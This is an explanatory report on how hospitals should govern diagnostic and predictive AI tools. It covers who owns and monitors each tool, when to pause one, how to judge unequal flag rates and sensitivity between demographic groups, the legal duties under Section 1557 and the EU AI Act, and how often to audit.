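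They do not give a reason, but a good one is that leads who have spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt a tool may be slow to conclude that it is failing, and may choose lenient limits for judging it. In the heart failure case, the oversight committee asked the revealing question, not the data scientists who had evaluated the model. Banks also separate these roles for their financial models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) describes the banks' "three lines of defense": front-line operations, risk management teams and internal auditors.

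The main drawback of outside monitoring is that outsiders know less about the tool and depend on its owners for information. A reasonable compromise would be for the leads to do the routine monitoring and for the governance team to have access to the same dashboard, so that it doesn't have to rely on the leads' summaries. Joyce and colleagues let each hospital decide which team monitors the tool after launch, as long as it is clear who is responsible.

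### Who does what

The table shows one workable way to divide the tasks. It draws on Joyce and colleagues, IHI, and Ngwu (2026), whose *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* proposes a similar scheme for heart tests. None of these sources sets out exactly this division, and the rules on pausing in particular are a suggestion. "Oversight group" means the governance team or committee.

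| Task | Who does it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Set the flag threshold | Clinical lead | The data science lead estimates the false flags and missed cases at each option |
| Set the performance limits that trigger a review | Both leads propose them; the oversight group approves them | They agree on the limits before launch, so nobody can loosen them to excuse a poor result |
| Read the dashboard | Data science lead | Tells the clinical lead about anything unusual |
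| Investigate a problem | Both leads and a clinical reviewer from the oversight group | The leads look for the cause with the reviewer, who records the findings |
| Contact the vendor | Data science lead about updates and faults; clinical lead about risks to patients | Both keep the hospital's own record of the version in use |
| Pause the tool | Clinical lead or oversight group | Either can act alone, but both must agree to restart it |
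| Replace a lead who leaves | Oversight group | Names a successor and updates the hospital's inventory of AI tools |

Suppose a vendor updates software that marks bleeding on head scans, and the share of scans it flags drops from 10% to 7%. The data science lead notices the drop, matches it to the date of the update and asks the vendor what changed. The software may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more bleeds, and the dashboard can't yet show which. The clinical lead therefore asks radiologists to reread a sample of unflagged scans without the AI. If they find bleeds the software missed, the clinical lead pauses it.

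The power to pause a tool matters most. Ngwu argues that governance is effective only when someone has both the information and the authority to act. Hospitals can easily give these to different people, for example if a data scientist sees the tool's performance decline but only a department head can switch it off. The data science lead could also have this power, though a clinician is better placed to judge what patients would lose if the tool were paused.

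Patients can lose a good deal when a model is switched off. If a hospital had used AI to cut its reading of screening mammograms by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, switching it off would give radiologists almost 80% more to read. Joyce and colleagues therefore recommend preparing a substitute workflow before launch. Someone must also be able to pause the model at night and at weekends, so each lead needs a deputy.

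Hospitals could easily neglect to replace leads who leave. A sepsis score may run for years after the physician who introduced it has moved to another job, and its alerts will keep appearing whether or not anyone is checking them. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to keep a searchable inventory of all their clinical AI tools, with the name of the person accountable for each. A hospital could check the inventory against its staff directory to find tools whose owners have left.

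### Several accountable groups, and possibly nobody in charge

US hospitals usually make several groups accountable for their AI. Chang and colleagues analysed a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association, in which 71% of hospitals said they used predictive AI with their electronic health records. The hospitals that used it reported who was accountable for evaluating it:

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
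|---|---|
| Committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| Designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| More than one of these | 74% |
| None of these | 3% |

These shares add up to an average of about 2.8 accountable groups or people per hospital. This could be a sign of healthy checks, like the three lines of defence in banking, or it could mean that each group assumes another is watching. The survey doesn't show which, because it did not establish who could stop a tool or who was responsible for a particular model. The answers Chang and colleagues list also include no data science role.

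In the same survey, 79% of hospitals said they monitored or evaluated predictive AI after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know whether they did. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models, the hospital probably has no clear chain of responsibility.

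These figures may overstate how well hospitals oversee AI. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size, hospitals with better oversight may have been more willing to take part. The survey also covered AI for billing and scheduling, so the 58% figure does not apply specifically to diagnostic tools.

Results from the 2025 hospital survey do not appear to be available yet, though the American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its questions about AI in this year's questionnaire. A survey of 233 health systems by the Healthcare Financial Management Association and a research firm gives some indication for 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* reports that 88% used AI but only 17% had both mature governance and a fully formed AI strategy. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is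 common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* adds that the most mature systems tended to be large, and that about 70% of the finance chiefs surveyed reported some kind of governance process. These figures are only a rough guide, because finance chiefs may not know much about how a radiology department checks its software.

The simplest way to keep responsibility clear is to give each task to one named person, even if committees advise them. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to record who is accountable for final safety decisions about each tool. Ngwu would delay a launch if responsibility were split among teams without a clear owner. Tasks also need a single owner when there are two leads, because nobody will act on a problem if the clinical lead assumes the data science lead would mention it and the data science lead assumes clinicians would complain.

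It is unclear how much any of these structures improves patients' outcomes. The accounts from Duke, Wisconsin and Bryan describe how each system works but do not compare it with an alternative. Chang and colleagues leave the effect of different governance frameworks on monitoring to future research. The argument for paired leads is based on the reasoning above and on examples such as the heart failure model.

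### Hospitals without data scientists

Many hospitals have nobody who could serve as a data science lead. Joyce and colleagues say that a hospital still needs an internal technology owner for a tool it buys, and some health systems give the job to a member of the IT staff. That person can track versions, report faults and make sure the data keep flowing, but may not be able to tell whether a drop in positive predictive value reflects a real decline or chance.

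IHI suggests filling this gap with an academic partner or an outside consultant. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends that small providers explore sharing services with their peers. One data scientist could then work with the clinical leads of several hospitals, but would still need each hospital's own data, since a cut-off that suits one hospital may not suit another.

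The vendor could also do the monitoring. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance issued by the Joint Commission and CHAI in September 2025, accepts vendor dashboards as a possible source of monitoring and advises hospitals to settle who is responsible for it in the contract. Vendor monitoring is cheap, but the vendor has an interest in good results and may choose a definition of success that favors its model. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, looked better when sepsis was defined by billing codes than by clinical criteria. A hospital that relies on a vendor's dashboard should at least choose the reference diagnosis itself and have its own clinicians check a sample of cases.

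Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure accuracy well, and hiring a data scientist would not change that. If a hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year measured a sensitivity of 62%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 74%. Pooling data across hospitals helps. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations and sends each organisation a report on its own performance. Such a registry can reveal a fault in a widely used product sooner than any single hospital could find it, though it may miss a problem confined to one hospital's scanner.

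Large hospitals are more likely to use predictive AI. In the 2024 survey, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Hospitals in larger systems were also more likely to test models locally for accuracy and bias. An independent hospital that can't arrange outside help should probably avoid tools whose missed cases nobody would notice.

### What certification and the law require

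The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas:

- governance
- data management
- reducing risk and bias
- monitoring of safety and effectiveness
- transparency, education and training

Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that to be certified, hospitals must have a formal governance structure, keep a registry of their AI products and track changes to them. The certification does not assess individual tools, so patients can't infer from it that a hospital's sepsis score, for example, is accurate.

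The Joint Commission does not require a clinical lead and a data science lead for each tool. It considered stricter rules on who should sit on governance bodies but decided against them because in small hospitals, according to its chief digital officer William Walders, "sometimes the chief operating officer is the same person who's fixing the boiler." This flexibility makes the certification attainable for more hospitals but allows some of the vagueness seen in the 2024 survey. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification (*HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI*, 2026).

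In their 2025 guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend appointing at least one person with technical expertise, ideally in AI, to lead the use of AI across the organisation. They also recommend a written policy that identifies who monitors AI tools, and regular updates for the hospital's board. They advise setting up a direct channel between the vendor and the people who monitor the tools, so that news of a software update reaches someone who can check its effects.

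CHAI published more detailed playbooks in May 2026. CHAI (2026) says that more than 150 health AI leaders contributed and that the playbooks offer a route to the Joint Commission's certification. According to CHAI's guide for community health centres, the main steps for a provider are to appoint a governance lead or chief AI officer, form a committee from several departments, define who can escalate a problem or override a decision, and set criteria for withdrawing a tool. In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), a nurse who helped write the playbooks says that contributors made sure to name nurses explicitly among the people who belong in AI governance. This matters for tools like COMPOSER, since nurses are the first to answer its alerts.

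CHAI's risk-rating tool rates a product as low risk on human review, one of several factors, if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it. This fits poorly with the evidence on deference. In the English experiment, experts reviewed every mammogram but still missed most of the cancers that the AI had not marked. A committee that relied on this rating could give too little monitoring to AI products that read images, since radiologists nearly always review their output. It would be safer to give the low rating only if the hospital had tested how often its reviewers catch the product's errors.

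European law will go further than the American certification, because it will make human oversight compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such AI, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, according to a summary by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. They must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A hospital could comply without appointing two leads for each tool, but it would need someone with the power to act.

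These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already regulate, so it probably applies to most diagnostic AI.

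## When should unequal flagging of demographic groups trigger a review?

A tool can perform well across a hospital and still fail one group of patients, so hospitals need to compare its results between groups defined by race, sex, age and other characteristics. The quickest comparison is the flag-rate ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool flags divided by the share it flags in a comparison group. A ratio far from 1 is a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that the tool is unfair, because one group may have more disease. A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the tool is fair either.

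### What the ratio can and can't show

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 10,000 patients, and the disease affects 10% of group A and 5% of group B. The first two columns of the table show the results if the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. The last column shows the results for group A if the sensitivity is only 60% and the specificity is about 92%. This could happen if the tool scored patients in group A too low, which would reduce both correct and false flags.

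| | Group B | Group A, equal accuracy | Group A, lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases flagged | 400 | 800 | 600 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| False flags | 950 | 900 | 750 |
| All flags | 1,350 | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 47% | 44% |

If the tool's error rates are the same in both groups, the flag-rate ratio is 1,700 ÷ 1,350, or 1.26. The tool flags group A more often only because the disease is more common in that group. A flag is still more likely to be correct in group A (47%) than in group B (30%).

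In the last column, the tool flags group A 1,350 times, the same as group B, and the ratio is exactly 1. But it misses 400 of the 1,000 cases in group A, twice as many as it would miss at group B's sensitivity. A dashboard that showed only flag rates would not reveal this difference.

One group can be flagged far more often than another without harm, as in a study of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which deposits of misfolded protein stiffen the heart. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of detecting one form of the disease among patients with heart failure in a Chicago health system. In the test set, 20% of Black patients and 4% of white patients had this form. A simple score based on age, sex, high blood pressure and heart measurements flagged Black patients 1.55 times as often as white patients.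 But its sensitivity was similar in the two groups (68% and 64%), and its specificity was 86% in both.

A flag from this score was also 3.4 times as likely to be right for a Black patient as for a white patient. Equalizing the flag rates would have meant either missing more amyloidosis in Black patients, in whom doctors already tend to miss the disease or diagnose it late, or sending more healthy white patients for tests.

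### Four kinds of equality

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness for predictive tools. Four of them cover most of what a hospital needs to check.

| Measure | What is the same in both groups | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flag rates ("demographic parity") | The share of patients flagged | One group gets less of a service that both need equally |
| Equal sensitivity ("equal opportunity") | The share of people with the disease who are flagged | Missed or late diagnosis |
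| Equalised odds | Both sensitivity and specificity | Missed disease, and unnecessary tests or treatment |
| Equal calibration | The actual risk of disease at any given score | Too much or too little treatment when clinicians act on the score itself |

When a risk score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the disease. If that were true of white patients but 30 of every 100 Black patients with the same score had the disease, a clinician who relied on the score would undertreat Black patients.

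When disease rates differ, no useful tool can have both equal flag rates and equalised odds. A group's flag rate depends on its disease rate:

flag rate = disease rate × sensitivity + (1 − disease rate) × (1 − specificity)

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the flag rates differ by the gap in disease rates multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In the example, this is 5 percentage points × 0.7, or 3.5 points, which accounts for the 350 extra flags in group A. The difference disappears only if the disease rates are equal or sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which means the tool is no better than chance.

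Equalised odds also conflicts with equal calibration. In the example, the tool flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by eight. In group A, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. In group B, they rise from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of 30%. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Unless disease rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated in both groups can't also have equal averages across the groups both for people with the disease and for people without it.

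Equal calibration usually conflicts with equal flag rates too. A calibrated score is higher on average in the group where the disease is more common, so a larger share of that group will normally pass a common cut-off.

A hospital therefore has to decide which equality matters most for each tool, and the decision should depend on what happens after a flag. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts which cancer patients at the Mount Sinai health system in New York will die within 180 days. A flag prompts the oncologist to discuss what the patient wants from further care. The researchers put equal sensitivity first, because a false flag leads only to a conversation, while a missed patient may die without having had one. Hourmozdi and colleagues also put missed cases first, because doctors already underdiagnose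 amyloidosis in Black patients.

If a flag led to a biopsy or a powerful drug, false flags would do more harm and equalised odds would be a better standard. False flags can also do harm indirectly. Ganta and colleagues warn that if a model keeps raising false flags about one group, clinicians may start to ignore its output for that group.

### How large a gap should prompt a review?

Before putting the cancer model into use, clinical leaders at Mount Sinai decided that any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 would count as showing no racial bias. The lower limit matches the "four-fifths rule" that US agencies use to screen for discrimination in hiring, and the upper limit is its inverse (1 ÷ 0.8). Neither limit has any particular medical meaning, and Ganta and colleagues call the choice of threshold arbitrary.

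The study applied the band to flag rates, sensitivity and false-flag rates in a test set of 43,274 patients, and all six comparisons between racial groups passed. Several comparisons, most of them involving Black patients, would have failed with a stricter band of 0.90 to 1.11. The reported accuracy and death rates imply that the model flagged about 38% of Black patients and 32% of white patients.

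Setting a band in advance is sensible, because otherwise a hospital can find a reason to accept whatever ratio it gets. But a ratio within this band can still leave a large difference in missed disease. If a tool has a sensitivity of 80% in one group and 64% in another, the ratio of the two is 0.80, which just passes. Yet the tool misses 20% of cases in the first group and 36% in the second. Hospitals should therefore compare the shares of cases missed as well as the shares found.

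The band has a different problem when applied to flag rates, because it is centred on 1 and the ratio expected from disease rates alone may be far from 1. A hospital can estimate the expected ratio by applying the comparison group's sensitivity and specificity to both groups' disease rates, then divide the observed ratio by that estimate. The table shows this calculation for the worked examples, the Mount Sinai model and two of the amyloidosis tools, one of which is EchoGo Amyloidosis, an AI that reads heart ultrasounds.

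| | Observed ratio | Expected ratio | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B, equal accuracy | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Groups A and B, lower sensitivity in A | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Cancer mortality model, Black and white patients | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.1 |
| Simple amyloidosis score, Black and white patients | 1.55 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis, Black and white patients | 2.91 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

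If a hospital applied the 0.80 to 1.25 band to the last column, it would review the tool that misses cases in group A, even though that tool's raw ratio looks perfect. It would also review EchoGo, whose specificity was 82% in Black patients and 92% in white patients. It would not review the simple amyloidosis score, though that score's raw ratio is well outside the band. Nobody appears to have tested this rule in practice, and it depends on accurate disease rates.

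A hospital that doesn't yet know its own disease rates can still watch for a change in the ratio. If a tool's ratio stays near 1.26 for a year and then jumps to 1.6 in the month after a software update, the update is a more likely cause than a sudden change in who is ill.

### When the reference diagnosis hides the gap

All the measures except equal flag rates depend on a reference diagnosis. If that is biased, an unfair tool can pass every check.

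The best-known case involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used not to diagnose patients but to select them for programmes that help people with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted patients' future health care costs as a stand-in for how much care they would need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score.

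Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with patients' health.

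Something similar can happen in diagnosis if a case counts only when a clinician suspects it. Suppose 100 patients in one group have sepsis, but clinicians recognise and treat only 80 of them. The software flags 64 of those 80 and four of the other 20. Its measured sensitivity is 80% (64 of 80), but its true sensitivity is 68% (68 of 100). If clinicians recognised every case in a second group and the software flagged 80% of them, it would appear to be equally sensitive in both groups. The four correct flags that clinicians didn't act on would also count as false alarms.

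This possibility limits what hospitals can conclude from the fairness audit in the 2026 test of Epic's updated sepsis model. Wong and colleagues compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity in four health systems. Older, male, white and non-Hispanic patients had higher recorded sepsis rates. Performance closely followed each group's rate, and the researchers saw no major departure suggesting that the model worked especially well or badly for any one group.

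The audit is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show which groups' cases the alerts would miss, because it compared groups by AUC rather than by sensitivity at the alert threshold. AUC doesn't depend on how common a disease is, so the model's accuracy is probably affected by something correlated with a group's sepsis rate, such as the complexity of its patients' illnesses.

The recorded sepsis rates may not be accurate either. In all four health systems, the rate for Black patients was roughly half to three-fifths of the rate for white patients. At Emory, it was 3.0% of encounters for Black patients and 4.9% for white patients. The study counted only cases that clinicians treated, so this gap could appear if clinicians were less likely to suspect sepsis in Black patients. It could also appear if Black patients were younger or came to the emergency department more often with minor problems,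 and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by using outcomes that don't depend on a clinician's suspicion. Death, which the Mount Sinai model predicts, is the clearest example. For sepsis, a hospital could count unplanned transfers to intensive care and patients who return seriously ill within a week. It could also have clinicians review the charts of a random sample of unflagged patients from each group.

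A chart review or further testing might change the results for EchoGo too. The patients counted as not having amyloidosis in that comparison had heart failure and no recorded diagnosis of amyloidosis, but many had probably never had a definitive test. Since doctors often miss the disease in Black patients, some of EchoGo's apparent false flags may have been real cases.

### How many cases does a comparison need?

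A hospital may see a gap between demographic groups long before it has enough cases to know whether the gap is real. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest and unplanned intubation in children's intensive care. The model ran silently for 90 days at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where 62 patients had 99 such events. It gave at least an hour's warning of 83% of events in white patients and 57% of events in Black patients.

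The P value for this difference was .07, meaning that if the model were equally sensitive in both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Tweedy and colleagues wrote that P-WIN "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups" because none of the differences was statistically significant, though they acknowledged that small numbers limited the test.

That conclusion is too strong. The model missed 43% of events in Black patients and 17% in white patients, and the ratio of the two sensitivities (0.69) would fail Mount Sinai's test. But only 15 Black patients had an event, so the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity was wide, from 33% to 81%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because some patients had several events and the model may tend to catch or miss all of one child's events.

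However, the researchers made five comparisons across sex, race, ethnicity and insurance, so one result like this is fairly likely by chance. They also report that an earlier test on patients from 2021 and 2022 found no such bias. The evidence doesn't show that P-WIN is biased, but it is more than enough to justify reading the records of the missed cases and collecting more data before the alerts go live.

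The uncertainty in a group's measured sensitivity depends mostly on the number of true cases in the group and much less on the total number of patients. For a sensitivity *s* measured on *n* true cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*). The table applies this formula to a measured sensitivity of 80%.

| True cases in the group | Margin either way | Patients needed if 5% have the disease |
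|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points | 200 |
| 50 | 11 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | 8 points | 2,000 |
| 250 | 5 points | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 20,000 |

Comparing two groups takes even more cases, because both sensitivity estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% sensitivity in one group and 70% in the other, a hospital would need about 290 cases in each group. Detecting a gap as wide as P-WIN's would take about 45 in each. If 15 Black children had an event in each three-month period, the Philadelphia hospital would need about nine months to reach 45 cases, counting one event per child.

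Hospitals can compare flag rates much sooner than measures that depend on confirmed diagnoses, which is the main reason to monitor them. With 1,000 patients in each group, the ratio of 1.26 in the worked example would have a 95% confidence interval of about 1.02 to 1.55, and the hospital could calculate it before any diagnoses were confirmed. Group B would include only 50 true cases from which to estimate sensitivity.

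#### Pooling time periods and hospitals

Pooling several months of data gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity but can hide a recent problem. If a software update made a tool worse for one group in November, that group's sensitivity for the whole year would barely change by the end of December. A reasonable compromise is to check flag rates monthly and sensitivity over a rolling 12 months, and to start a new count whenever the software or the cut-off changes.

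Pooling data from different hospitals can also create a misleading racial gap. In Wong's study, Black patients accounted for 66% of encounters at Emory and 5% at Oregon Health & Science University. If a model worked better at one of these health systems than the other, the pooled figures would show a racial gap even if the model worked equally well for Black and white patients within each. Hospitals that share data should compare groups within each site first and then combine the differences.

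#### Intersecting groups

A tool can also look fair when checked separately by race and by sex but perform worse for a group defined by both. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% in white women and Black men and 70% in white men and Black women, with equal numbers of cases in each group. Its sensitivity would then be 80% for white patients, Black patients, women and men.

Testing every combination of race, sex and age isn't feasible. Five racial groups, two sexes and three age bands make 30 combinations, so a hospital with 300 cases would have an average of ten in each, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. It would do better to choose in advance a few combinations where there is a medical reason for concern, such as older women in a test for heart attacks. For the rest, clinicians can read the missed cases individually and look for a pattern.

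These audits often exclude small groups. Tweedy and colleagues left out groups with fewer than ten events, and Ganta and colleagues left out Native American patients, of whom there were fewer than 50. Omitting an unreliable figure is reasonable, but the hospital should then record that it doesn't know how well the tool works for that group.

#### Missing race data

Race was unknown for 8% of encounters at MetroHealth in Wong's study, and the Mount Sinai researchers had to combine "other" and "unknown" into one category that made up 19% of patients. These patients may differ from the rest. For example, some may have arrived too ill to answer questions, and others may have declined.

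A hospital should report patients whose race is unknown as a separate group rather than drop them, and should check how much they could change the result. Suppose a tool flags 40 of 50 cases in patients recorded as Black (80%) and three of ten cases in patients whose race is unknown. If all ten were Black, the sensitivity would be 43 of 60, or 72%. If that extreme assumption wouldn't change the decision about whether to review the tool, the missing data don't matter much. Broad categories cause a similar problem. P-WIN's "other" group included Asian, Native American and Middle Eastern patients, so a failure in any one of these groups could easily go unnoticed.

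### Carrying out the review

When a ratio crosses its limit, the two leads and the oversight group's reviewer can work through the possible causes in the following order, starting with those that are easiest to check.

1. Check the data. The team should look for missing inputs, recent changes in how staff record race, and patients for whom the tool produced no result. In the amyloidosis comparison, at least one of the two ultrasound AIs gave no usable result for 1,432 of 4,800 patients, and a group with more failed scans could lose out without affecting the accuracy figures. How the software fills gaps matters too. Ganta's model replaces a missing value with the median for all patients, so a sick patient who has had few blood tests may look average. An input can also be biased in itself. Pulse oximeters, for example, can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which could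 make a deterioration score too low.

2. Compare disease rates. The team can calculate the expected flag-rate ratio and see how much of the gap remains. It should also ask whether the recorded rates are believable or whether clinicians may be missing disease in one group.

3. Compare errors. For each group, the team needs the sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and calibration, all with confidence intervals. Clinicians should read a sample of missed cases and false flags from each group.

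4. Try other thresholds. If sensitivity is equal at most cut-offs but not at the one in use, moving the cut-off may solve the problem. If one group does worse at every cut-off, the model itself probably needs work.

5. Follow the patients after the flag. A tool may flag two groups fairly while staff respond faster to one of them, so the team should compare how often staff dismiss alerts and how long patients wait for treatment. It shouldn't assume that case-level review will correct a biased model, since clinicians followed predictions that researchers had deliberately biased even when heat maps exposed the flaw.

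The order matters because the same ratio can require different responses. If group A's flags fell because a laboratory feed failed, the hospital needs to repair the feed. If they fell because the model misses disease in group A, the hospital may need to flag that group more often. If group A really has less disease than before, nothing needs fixing.

The mildest remedy for a flawed model is to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its scores to match the risks the hospital observes. That won't help if the model predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer of the cost algorithm on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs. Under the original algorithm, Black patients had more chronic illness than White patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess by 84%.

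If a model can't be fixed quickly, the hospital can restrict its use, for example by not using it for an age group in which it performs badly, or by keeping its flags but telling staff not to take reassurance from a low score. Withdrawing the model is right if patients would be better off without it, but a gap between groups doesn't prove that. P-WIN caught 57% of events in Black patients, while the hospital's existing warning tool caught 39% of events in all patients and staff identified 23% in meetings. Tweedy and colleagues don't report how the older methods performed for Black patients, but returning to them could widen the racial gap or leave every group worse off. The team should compare each group's results with and without the tool.

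### Should groups have different thresholds?

If a tool misses more disease in one group, the most direct remedy is a lower cut-off for that group. In the worked example, raising group A's sensitivity from 60% to 80% would find 200 more cases but also add 150 false flags. A tool that ignores group membership is still not neutral if the same score means a higher risk in one group than in another. Doctors already use different cut-offs for some groups. For example, a common blood test for clots has a higher cut-off for older patients because normal levels rise with age.

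The case against separate cut-offs is strongest for race. Race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's biology. A hospital would have to decide which cut-off applies to a patient of mixed or unknown race, and it would need hundreds of cases in each group to set the cut-offs reliably. If the score is equally well calibrated in both groups, separate cut-offs mean that two patients with the same risk get different care because of their race.

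Adjusting for race has also gone badly in medicine. Laboratories long used an equation for kidney function that gave a different result for Black patients. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) notes that the equation led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists, and suggests switching to a version without race. However, Ganta and colleagues point out that a model without race may overlook social conditions that affect patients' health.

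A hospital should usually look for the cause of the gap before it considers separate cut-offs by race. Better inputs, a better reference diagnosis or a lower cut-off for everyone can raise the tool's sensitivity for a group without treating patients differently by race. A lower cut-off also produces more false flags in both groups, which may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a second look. Separate cut-offs by age or sex are easier to defend when good evidence shows that the underlying biology differs.

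### What Section 1557 requires

In the United States, the main federal rule on this subject comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include both sepsis scores and paper flowcharts.

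Since July 2024, the regulation has banned hospitals from discriminating through their use of such tools. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. Many risk scores use age or sex, so the two newer duties probably cover a large share of diagnostic AI. Software that analyses only the pixels of a scan may fall outside them, but the general ban still applies to it.

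The regulation sets no limit on flag-rate ratios and doesn't require a particular audit. The HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests auditing tools in real use, training staff, and having a qualified person review outputs. It judges each case on factors such as the hospital's size, what it knew about the tool and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. Hospitals don't have to obtain the data on which a vendor trained its model, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024). But a hospital with reason to think that a tool could discriminate should consult the developer or public sources.

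These duties remained in force in late 2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that extended it to gender identity, but not the provision on decision support tools. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the regulation still applies. HHS said in June that it would continue to enforce the protections on race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining protections on sex.

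How vigorously HHS will do so for AI is much less certain. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology warned that changing priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made its enforcement plans "less clear". In July 2026, HHS changed its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, an older law against racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. A policy no longer breaches those rules merely because it has unequal effects, though HHS will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

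LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, says the July change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may come to interpret the two the same way. It is therefore unclear whether the department would act against a hospital whose tool misses more disease in Black patients if nobody intended that result. Separate cut-offs by race may now carry more legal risk because they deliberately treat patients differently, and a hospital should take legal advice before adopting them. A written record of which tools use protected characteristics, what gaps the hospital found and how it responded would help show reasonable efforts under the 2024 regulation.

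## How often should a model be audited, and what should trigger an extra review?

Hospitals need both scheduled audits and triggered reviews, because a model can fail gradually or suddenly. A yearly audit can show that a model has drifted, but on average it would detect the damage from a bad software update six months late. There is little evidence on which interval is best. Hospitals can reasonably automate the quick checks and run them constantly, and schedule full audits based on how much harm an error could do and how many confirmed cases they have.

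### Scheduled audits

Published guidance mostly recommends monitoring riskier tools more closely, without specifying how often. Joyce and colleagues suggest that low-risk tools may need only user feedback and periodic qualitative reviews, while higher-risk tools may need more, but they give no intervals. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, recommends continuous monitoring with periodic reports on accuracy, calibration, drift and subgroups, but doesn't specify how often to issue them.

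*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of the field and found that monitoring methods and thresholds for action were poorly standardised, and that there was little mature evidence from tools in routine care. Any schedule that sets audit frequency by risk tier is therefore a convention, and the one below is only a suggestion.

| Risk if the output is wrong | Example | Automated checks | Full accuracy audit |
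|---|---|---|---|
| High: urgent treatment comes late | Sepsis score, detection of bleeding in the brain | Daily | Every three months in the first year, then every six |
| Medium: a later test would usually catch the error in time | Yearly screening for diabetic eye disease | Weekly | Yearly |
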